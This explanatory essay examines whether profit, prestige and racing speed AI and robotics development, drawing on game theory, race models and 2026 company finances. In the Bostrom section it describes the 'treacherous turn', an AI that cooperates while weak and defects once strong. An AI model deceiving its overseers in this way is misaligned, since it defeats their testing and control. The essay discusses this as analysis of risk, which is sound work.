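# Profit, prestige and competition in AI and robotics, and their effect on the pace of development

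## The idea that profit and prestige keep AI development going

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems able to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Robotics applies much of the same research to machines that act in the physical world. Private companies now do most of the leading work. Companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Success can make their founders, staff and shareholders very rich and their scientists famous. Some of these people say the technology could do grave harm, through misuse or through systems that nobody can control.

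Critics of the industry often connect these two facts, claiming that profit and prestige, and the rivalry for them, keep development going when the builders themselves see reasons to slow down. The weakest version of this claim is that rewards are one reason development continues at all, which hardly anyone would deny. A stronger version is that development runs faster than it would if the rewards were smaller. An even stronger version is that it runs faster than the builders themselves would choose if each could be sure that the others would slow down too. Evidence for a weaker version is not necessarily evidence for a stronger one.

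### Bostrom's scenario

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines how warnings about AI might fail. Over years and decades, AI spreads into trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes, and a drone fires on civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become less common, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group comes close to building a machine with general intelligence, tests it in a closed environment, and sees only good behaviour. Anyone who still predicts disaster has to argue against both the safety record and the test results.

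In Bostrom's account, money and careers help keep AI development going. By the time human-level AI is close, large industries have "vested interests in robotics and machine intelligence", and many people regard these fields as key to economic competitiveness and military security. Prestigious scientists have built their careers on the work. Researchers have pursued human-level AI for most of a century and will not abandon the effort just as it is about to succeed. Bostrom sums up the attitude as "Too much has been invested to pull back now". The book's list also includes "safety rituals", which the excerpt leaves out. Bostrom means gestures that make the participants look responsible without slowing them much.

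This is a thought experiment, and Bostrom offers no data for it. Half of the six obstacles in the book concern evidence rather than greed: earlier alarms proved false, smarter systems have so far been safer, and the final tests went well. Judges with no money or reputation at stake could also approve the project on that record. In the story they would be wrong, because the AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The scenario therefore includes profit and prestige but doesn't show how much they contribute to the decision to go ahead.

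### From reward to pressure

A reward can change the pace of development only if it affects somebody's decision, which it might do in at least four ways.

Investors are one source of pressure to keep developing AI. Developers pay for research with other people's money, often long before their products cover the cost. Shareholders expect a return, and lenders expect repayment by a set date. A company that holds back a product for six months still has to pay its bills, and may have to raise more capital with less to show for the last round. Even a chief executive with no interest in money would feel this pressure.

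Personal wealth is a more direct incentive to keep developing AI. Founders and employees often hold shares or options in their company, so their wealth rises and falls with its value. The people who would have to approve a delay may therefore lose the most from it.

Status is standing among peers and the public, gained through discoveries, prizes, rank or being first. It can create more pressure to move quickly than money does. A firm that postpones revenue may still earn it later, but credit for a discovery goes mostly to whoever makes it first, so a scientist who waits may lose it for good. If people in a field admired restraint, however, the desire for status could encourage it.

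Finally, profits can buy political influence. Lobbying and campaign donations may weaken or delay rules that would have slowed every firm at once. Governments may also delay regulation without any such spending. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay in the magazine Noema that describes a loop built on talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In this loop, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is taking shape, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. The essay argues for this loop but does not measure it. It does illustrate how the expectation of profit can have effects years before there is any profit.

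### Momentum

Bostrom's line about having invested too much to pull back is about momentum, the tendency of a project to continue because money, careers and institutions already depend on it. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the concept of "technological momentum" in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification from 1880 to 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that a large technology acquires inertia once it is widely used. Engineers have learned its specialized skills, factories make its specialized parts, and banks and investors have money tied up in the equipment. Government agencies, professional societies and universities add to this inertia.

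A good deal of the momentum in AI development comes from assets whose future value depends on development continuing. A data centre full of AI chips is worth a lot if training continues and much less if it stops. The same is true of an engineer's ten years of specialised skill. People who hold these assets have a reason to carry on, whatever they think of the original decision, even though money already spent is not in itself a reason to spend more.

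Hughes did not think that momentum made a technology unstoppable. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), the online edition of an interview from the mid-1980s, he describes how the British protected their local governments for many years by rejecting large, interregional power systems. According to Hughes, large corporations tend to hold a set course and make small corrections to it. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) recounts that the inventor Elmer Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had already invested skill, knowledge and capital. Momentum in Hughes's sense explains why firms continue with what they already do, and it can even delay the arrival of something new, so it may not be enough on its own to explain the speed of AI development.

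### Races

A race is competition in which arriving before a rival brings a reward, so each side has a reason to hurry. Unlike momentum, a race requires no past commitments, so even a newly founded company can be in one. If the rival disappeared, the pressure of the race would disappear too, but the data centres, debts and careers that sustain momentum would remain.

Two competing firms can both hurry even when each would prefer that they both slow down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms A and B will earn 10 units of revenue between them. If they move at the same pace, each earns 5. If only one hurries, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Hurrying means skipping safety work, so each firm that hurries adds an expected loss of 2 for itself and 2 for the other firm, through accidents, lawsuits and public backlash.

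| | B slows down | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 by hurrying and 5 by slowing down. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by slowing down. A does better by hurrying in either case, and so does B. Both therefore hurry and get 1 each, when they would have got 5 each if both had slowed down. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or wrong about the risks. The outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

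The result depends on the sizes of the revenue and the expected loss. A firm that hurries while its rival holds back gains 3 units of revenue and bears 2 units of expected loss. If the loss were 4, hurrying alone would bring 8 − 4 = 4, so the firm would do better to hold back and receive 5 from a joint slowdown. A larger potential profit has the opposite effect, giving the firm more reason to hurry. The table also assumes that the firms choose once, cannot see each other's work, and cannot make a binding promise. Mathematical models of AI races change some of these assumptions, which sometimes changes the outcome.

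Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect that a race could lead developers to invest less in safety research and to accept fewer delays for installing and testing methods of control. They add that developers would have less room to use methods that take a lot of computing power or hamper performance. For example, a firm might leave out a finished safeguard because it made the product slower than a competitor's.

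### Costs that fall on others

The table included only the two firms. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person who acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes AI risk partly as a market failure of this kind. Its example is a system that lets people create intimate images of others without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which isn't part of the developer's cost of making the product. Companies have less reason to pay for prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and it is uncertain how well existing liability law will cover such harms.

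Competition adds to the problem, since a firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Bengio and colleagues mostly hedge their claims, writing about what companies "may" face. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long term.

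Externalities arise even without a race. A single firm with no competitors would still spend too little on protecting other people if it counted only its own losses. Externalities can also be good. When an AI system helps to find a drug, patients and other scientists may gain far more than the developer can charge for, which taken alone is an argument that development is too slow. Whether the pursuit of profit makes the pace too fast for society as a whole therefore depends on how the uncounted harms compare with the uncounted benefits, and people disagree sharply about both.

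### Other reasons to hurry

Developers might press on for reasons that have little to do with profit or prestige, most obviously because they believe in the technology's benefits. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human abilities, could dramatically improve health and lifespan, but people alive today will benefit only if these improvements come soon enough. People who care a lot about their own survival, or their family's, may judge a path of development by whether it is fast enough to save them. A developer who believes this has a reason to hurry even without a financial stake or competitors.

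Scientific curiosity is another motive. Bostrom mentions the excitement of researchers who have a promising technique. People worked on human-level AI for decades before they could make fortunes from it, so motives other than profit can sustain the research, though perhaps not at anything like the present scale.

National security is harder to separate from the original claim because it can also produce a race. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and Bengio and colleagues say that countries may face the same trade-off between speed and safety as firms, particularly if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. Countries in that race are competing for security, so removing the profit motive from companies would not end it.

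Some people also believe that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has real consequences. A developer who thinks advanced AI is inevitable will see little point in holding back.

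A founder can want cures, fame and money at once. Belief in AI's benefits helps companies raise capital, and talk of foreign rivals helps those that want light regulation argue for it. Self-interest is also an easy explanation for what one's opponents do, which is a reason to be wary of it. Critics say that developers want to get rich, and some developers say that their critics want attention and grants. Either accusation could be true of a particular person without explaining the pace of the field.

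### What would count as evidence

The claim that rewards cause the pace of development means that development would be slower if rewards were smaller and everything else were unchanged. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so the best substitute is a comparison in which one factor varies and the rest stay roughly the same. Hughes had something close to this with electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* recounts that Chicago and Berlin built a few large power stations in the same era that London built a great many small ones, and that Hughes traced the differences to local political jurisdictions and the economic interests of large customers.

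AI offers few comparisons that clean, but weaker evidence can add up. Experimenters can vary a prize at random and see whether people take more risks to win it. If a company cuts short its safety tests days after a rival's launch, the timing is also evidence. So are internal records of why managers made a decision, and testimony from people who lose money or friends by giving it. To isolate the effect of status, researchers could look for haste where credit is at stake but money is not. It would count against the claim if laboratories with no profit to make worked equally fast, or if a developer gave up large gains to slow down while its competitors carried on.

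The size of the rewards does not show that they keep AI development going. Money may be following progress instead of causing it, since investors like to back technology that is already advancing quickly. Or a shared belief that AI will transform the economy may be attracting both the money and the scientists.

More money does not obviously mean faster progress. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. Grace was writing in 2014 about technology in general, and frontier AI is probably different because it depends so heavily on computing power, which money can buy. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with costs growing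 about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. But money can speed up development whatever the motive for spending it. A donor with no interest in profit could pay for the same computers and get much the same speed.

Large profits might even make some firms more cautious. A company with a valuable business has more to lose from a disaster, and more to spend on preventing one, than a start-up with a few months of cash left.

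## Where revenue, profit and investment go in AI and robotics

In late 2026, the largest profits in AI go to companies that sell chips and computing power. The two best-known model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, lose money or roughly break even. Investors still value each at more than a trillion dollars because they expect large profits later.

News reports often mix up four measures of a company's finances. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs. Operating profit subtracts the costs of running the business, and net profit also accounts for interest, tax and accounting adjustments. Free cash flow is the cash the business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, which is not money the company has.

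A company's net loss can be much larger than its operating loss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but an operating loss of only $1.3 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the notes became worth more to their holders as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic. The increase accounted for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss of about $80 billion, although Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributes that loss largely to computing costs.

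### From customers to chipmakers

Customers pay the model developers, who spend much of the money on computing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier. It spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure. The Tribune reports an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic blamed the reversal mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it secured through short-term deals because customer demand exceeded its existing capacity. Those deals cost much more than its multi-year contracts.

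OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earns less and loses far more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company therefore spent about $2 for every $1 of revenue, and investors cover the gap. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) put the company's February forecast for the year at $25 billion.

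Much of this spending becomes revenue for cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing power. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, an amount equal to about four-fifths of what OpenAI earned from customers that year. Google's cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of $11.1 billion, more than triple the profit a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Some of that came from cloud services that have little to do with AI.

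Cloud companies in turn spend heavily on data centres and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter but had a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. This can happen because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, while the company pays for it upfront. Alphabet's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, was $51.4 billion that quarter. It expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, as TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports.

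Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, keeps more of this money as profit than any other company in the chain. In the quarter to 25 October it earned a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents on each dollar, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Its data centre business brought in $107.6 billion, including $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies.

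The table lists these results alongside company valuations. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* gives the valuations of Nvidia and Anthropic on 19 November, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation from its latest financing.

| | Revenue, latest quarter | Profit or loss | Valuation |
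|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion net profit | $3.6 trillion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion operating profit | (part of Alphabet) |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss | $1.75 trillion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion operating loss | $1.25 trillion |

If Nvidia kept up that quarter's profit for a year, its valuation would be about 14 times its yearly profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have no profit to compare, but all three companies have revenue. If each quarter's revenue is multiplied by four, Nvidia's valuation is about 8 times its yearly sales, Anthropic's is 26 times and OpenAI's is 31 times. Nvidia's investors are mostly paying for a business that is already profitable, while investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are betting that those companies will become profitable.

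Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, alongside smaller purchases by five other suppliers of chips and cloud services, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic will spend a good deal of what it raises on computing, so some of the money will return to these investors as revenue. They can gain from Anthropic's expansion even if it never makes much profit. The Bank of England warned in its July report that companies are so dependent on each other that one piece of bad news could lower expected profits for many of them at once, according to Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*.

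### Measuring concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They square each firm's percentage share of sales and add up the results, which gives larger firms disproportionate weight. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly gives 10,000, and ten equal firms give 1,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

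Nobody has published complete sales figures for AI models, because Google, Microsoft and others combine theirs with sales of other products. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are enough to set a rough lower limit on market concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Together they earned $27 billion in the third quarter. If they were the whole market, their shares would be 63 and 37 percent and the index would be about 5,340. If other developers earned another $10 billion, and each was so small that their squared shares added almost nothing, the index would still be about 2,840. It could fall below 1,800 only if the others together earned more than about $19.5 billion, roughly twice OpenAI's revenue. The estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI count sales made through cloud partners in the same way.

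This index measures the concentration of revenue. It doesn't work for profit when some firms make losses, because a loss has no meaningful percentage share. In the table, profit appears even more concentrated than revenue, and in a different place, with the chipmaker. A developer in a hurry may therefore be pursuing profit that currently goes to its suppliers. The degree of concentration also doesn't determine whether firms race, because two firms that each fear losing customers to the other may hurry more than twenty that expect to share the market.

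### What a $1.75 trillion valuation requires

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81.3 billion. Observer reports that about $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the rest, about $79.4 billion before fees, went to the company. The separate sale to the seven technology companies was worth another $26 billion.

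At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted stock, and $1.1 trillion without them, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at $1.75 trillion. They later fell below $83, then recovered to 45% above that level by 3 December.

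If investors will pay 25 times a mature company's yearly earnings, a company valued at $1.75 trillion needs $70 billion of profit a year ($1,750 billion ÷ 25) to justify its valuation. Nvidia earned almost that much in one quarter, but Anthropic has not yet made an operating profit over a full year. At Nvidia's multiple of about 14, the required profit would be $125 billion a year.

To make $70 billion in operating profit at Google Cloud's 36% operating margin, Anthropic would need about $194 billion in yearly revenue, and more to make that much after tax. At the end of October its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was $81 billion. Exame (2026) reports that banks were projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, and argues that Anthropic can reach this only if it keeps releasing more capable models quickly. That is plausible, though Anthropic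 could also grow by selling existing models to more customers.

If shareholders discount future profits at 10% a year, $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. A one-year delay to every future profit, with nothing else changed, would then reduce the company's value from $1.75 trillion to $1.59 trillion ($1.75 trillion ÷ 1.10). The loss of about $160 billion is nearly twice what the IPO raised, but it is only 9% of the company's value, and Anthropic's shares moved by more than that within their first two weeks.

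A delay that rivals don't share could cost a company much more, because its customers might leave for good. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). On these assumptions, a high valuation gives a company a modest reason to oppose a slowdown by everyone and a strong reason to oppose slowing down alone.

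Shareholders can't easily make Anthropic do what they want, since the founders control just over half of the ordinary votes. But a low share price still makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the wealth of staff who own shares.

### Payments that continue during a pause

Anthropic has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of computing power, equipment and related services. About $447.5 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Most of the rest extends as far as 2045.

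Anthropic would owe many of these payments even if it stopped training new models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company is to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft for cloud services "regardless of actual usage". Most of these cloud agreements can't be cancelled. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, under contracts that run until 2033 and 2034. During a pause, it could still save on short-term computing deals and perhaps on hiring.

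Ordinary debt matters much less. Anthropic owed only $6.2 billion at the end of September, all of it in convertible notes held by Amazon. Most of its long-term obligations are to the companies that supply its computers, several of which are also shareholders.

Anthropic could probably afford a temporary pause in training. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it expected about $104.8 billion more from the November share sales after fees. The total, $236.7 billion, is more than three times the commitments due in the following year. Revenue would continue during a pause because customers could still use the existing models, and the computers no longer needed for training could serve them. Anthropic had more demand than capacity, so a pause might even improve its finances for a while. Its finances would suffer later if competitors released better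 models and customers left, because its commitments would still be due. The cash would cover only about half of what Anthropic has to pay by the end of 2030.

OpenAI has less financial room. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, but it has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. That is nearly $190 billion a year over four years, while its annualised revenue in November was $50 billion. OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow several times over or investors keep supplying money, and both are harder to achieve without new models. Hindustan Times attributes OpenAI's flat sales that autumn largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2, so releasing a new model doesn't guarantee growth.

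These contracts add to the industry's momentum. The developers signed them voluntarily while saying publicly that AI could be very dangerous.

### The stock market's dependence on AI

A slowdown would also affect people outside the AI industry. AI-related companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to Reporter.gr. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. The two estimates presumably use different definitions of "AI", as a company like Alphabet still earns most of its revenue from advertising.

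The Bank of England estimated in July that a sharp fall in AI shares could shrink the British economy by 2.2%. Borrowing to fund AI adds to the economy's exposure. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

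All this gives governments a reason to dislike a slowdown even if they have no interest in the developers' profits. Investors seem to worry about one too. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* describes AI shares swinging wildly in the summer and early autumn of 2026 amid fears that development might slow. Neither the Bank's forecast nor the swings in the market establish that governments have held back from regulating AI to protect share prices.

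Investors also punish companies for spending too much. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading in October, when it reported disappointing profit and enormous capital spending. On 4 December, AI shares fell around the world after news that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI had been trying to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Financial markets can therefore slow AI development as well as speed it up, and when they slow it, the reason is usually doubt about profits rather than concern about safety.

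### Robot makers

Robotics is a much smaller business than AI. Nvidia groups its robotics sales with those for personal computers, games and cars, and the whole category brought in $8.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with $107.6 billion from data centres.

The established part of the robotics industry makes robotic arms for factories. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, 54% of them in China. The total was slightly below the 2022 record. The better firms are profitable. Fanuc, a Japanese company that also makes factory controls, earned an operating profit of about 20% of its sales in the year to March 2025. But few people would call the competition between these firms reckless. They sell to manufacturers that want reliable machines and can calculate what a robot will save them.

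Investors put a much higher price on humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape and might eventually do many kinds of work. In October 2025 the Swiss engineering group ABB agreed to sell its robotics division to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, for about $5.4 billion. The division was one of the world's largest industrial robot businesses, and it was profitable, with revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024. A month earlier Figure, a Californian start-up that had only just begun placing humanoids with customers, had announced new funding at a valuation of $39 billion, about seven times the price of ABB's division.

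China has even more competitors. In November 2025 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, counted more than 150 humanoid robot makers and warned of a flood of very similar products. If 150 firms had equal sales, the concentration index would be 67. UBTech, one of the better-known Chinese makers, lost about 1.2 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 1.3 billion yuan ($180 million).

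No firm in such a crowded market can count on large profits. Investment could still push firms to move quickly, because a start-up's immediate reward for speed is its next round of funding. Some products seem to have gone on sale early. In October 2025, the start-up 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with remote human operators to help with chores it couldn't yet do alone. This may have been hasty, but it is also a sensible way to collect training data.

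In a more direct accusation, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleged in a November 2025 lawsuit that the company had presented a safety plan to prospective investors, then gutted it in the same month that the funding round closed. He also alleged that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company fired him for raising such concerns. Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the allegations false. If the allegations are true, Figure wrote the plan because investors were interested in safety and dropped it once it had their money.

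Competition can also lead a company to leave a market. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and an increasingly competitive market. General Motors was able to leave despite that investment, perhaps because it still had a profitable car business, which a start-up that makes only humanoid robots doesn't have.

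Humanoid robot makers earn little profit but are moving faster than industrial robot makers, which earn steady profits. This fits the idea that expected profit affects the pace of development more than present profit does. But humanoids are also a newer technology, which engineers would probably be improving quickly anyway, and the Chinese government supports the industry for its own reasons.

### Tesla's pay award

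Tesla has tied the pay of its chief executive, Elon Musk, partly to robots. In November 2025 its shareholders approved an award for him of up to about 424 million shares, which Tesla's 2025 proxy statement divides into twelve equal parts. To earn each part, Musk has to reach both a target for Tesla's market value, starting at $2 trillion and ending at $8.5 trillion, and one of twelve operating targets. The operating targets include delivering one million robots and having one million robotaxis in commercial operation.

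Musk's award gives him an unusually clear financial incentive to produce robots in large numbers, but the incentive is weaker than it looks. Eight of the operating targets concern earnings and two concern cars and driving software, so he could collect most of the award without delivering any robots. The award also runs for ten years and gives no bonus for reaching the robot target early.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would stop making two of its older car models and use the factory space for Optimus, its humanoid robot. He had been promoting Optimus since 2021, and already owned so much Tesla stock that a successful robot would have made him a lot of money even without the award, so the timing alone doesn't show that the award influenced the decision.

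### Waymo and the freeway pause

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a working product but probably still loses a great deal of money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of other experimental businesses. In the second quarter of 2026, this group had revenue of $382 million and an operating loss of $1.8 billion, up from $1.24 billion a year earlier, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* (2026). In February, investors valued Waymo alone at $126 billion, about 80 times the whole group's yearly revenue. By October, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities.

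On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that a week later the cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

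California acted against Waymo over a few specific failures, despite the company's strong overall safety record. Waymo had reported, from its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Neither Waymo's valuation nor its parent's $265.1 billion in cash and securities prevented the state's action.

The state had some advantages that a regulator of AI models might lack. Police can see Waymo's cars on public roads, and a ban on one type of road is easy to define and enforce. The ban also applied only to deployment. Waymo could keep developing its software and earning money from city rides, so obeying harmed it far less than a halt to research would have. Alphabet could easily absorb the losses, whereas a start-up that depended on freeway rides for its next round of funding would have had more reason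 to fight the ban.

### Spending and motive

Financial accounts record what a company spent, but the same spending can have very different motives. Alphabet may be building data centres because cloud computing is profitable, because its managers fear that chatbots will replace its search engine, or because they believe that AI will cure diseases. Even a developer that cared only about safety might sign contracts like Anthropic's if it thought that making AI safe required studying the most capable models.

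Companies explain some of their reasoning in a prospectus, the document they publish before selling shares. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That supports the idea of a race. But Anthropic wrote the document for investors, who want to hear about growth, and for regulators, who require a long list of risks, so its managers might give each other a different explanation.

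Company accounts don't record prestige, but some entries suggest motives other than personal greed. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches donations to charity. People who give away their shares presumably care about something besides being rich, but their gifts are larger if the shares are worth more, so they still have an incentive to keep the company growing.

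Accounts also don't show what a company would have done with less money. OpenAI's smaller funding round may partly test this. If OpenAI trains fewer or smaller models as a result, that would be evidence that money limits the pace of development, but it would reveal little about why OpenAI wants to develop AI.

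## Models of the prize for being first

In mathematical models of a race, the prize is the extra gain that goes to whoever arrives first or leads. Researchers can rerun a model with a smaller prize and see what changes. A larger prize generally makes the modelled developers hurry more. The effect of adding competitors depends on the model. The sizes of the effects do too, because nobody has measured the inputs.

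### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

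A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e*, a number between 0 and 1, enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The prize in this model is *e*, the amount a team loses by coming second, which could stand for lost profit or lost fame just as well as hatred.

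Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win. If it chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, which brings a payoff of almost *s* − *D*. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

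The leader can raise its safety to *D*/*e* before the second team has a reason to overtake. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Its safety level is therefore the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*, or min(1, *D*/*e*) in the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. If *e* rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8.

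Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the second team chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*) times the leader's. By staying close behind, the second team can make the leader reckless even though it will never win. In the example with *e* = 0.5, the second team's safety level is 0.2 and the leader's is 0.4. The leader is also 0.2 more capable, so the two teams have equal scores, and the leader would lose if it took any more care.

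### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, the differences in capability tend to be large too, so a team gains less by cutting safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

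| Probability of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **μ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

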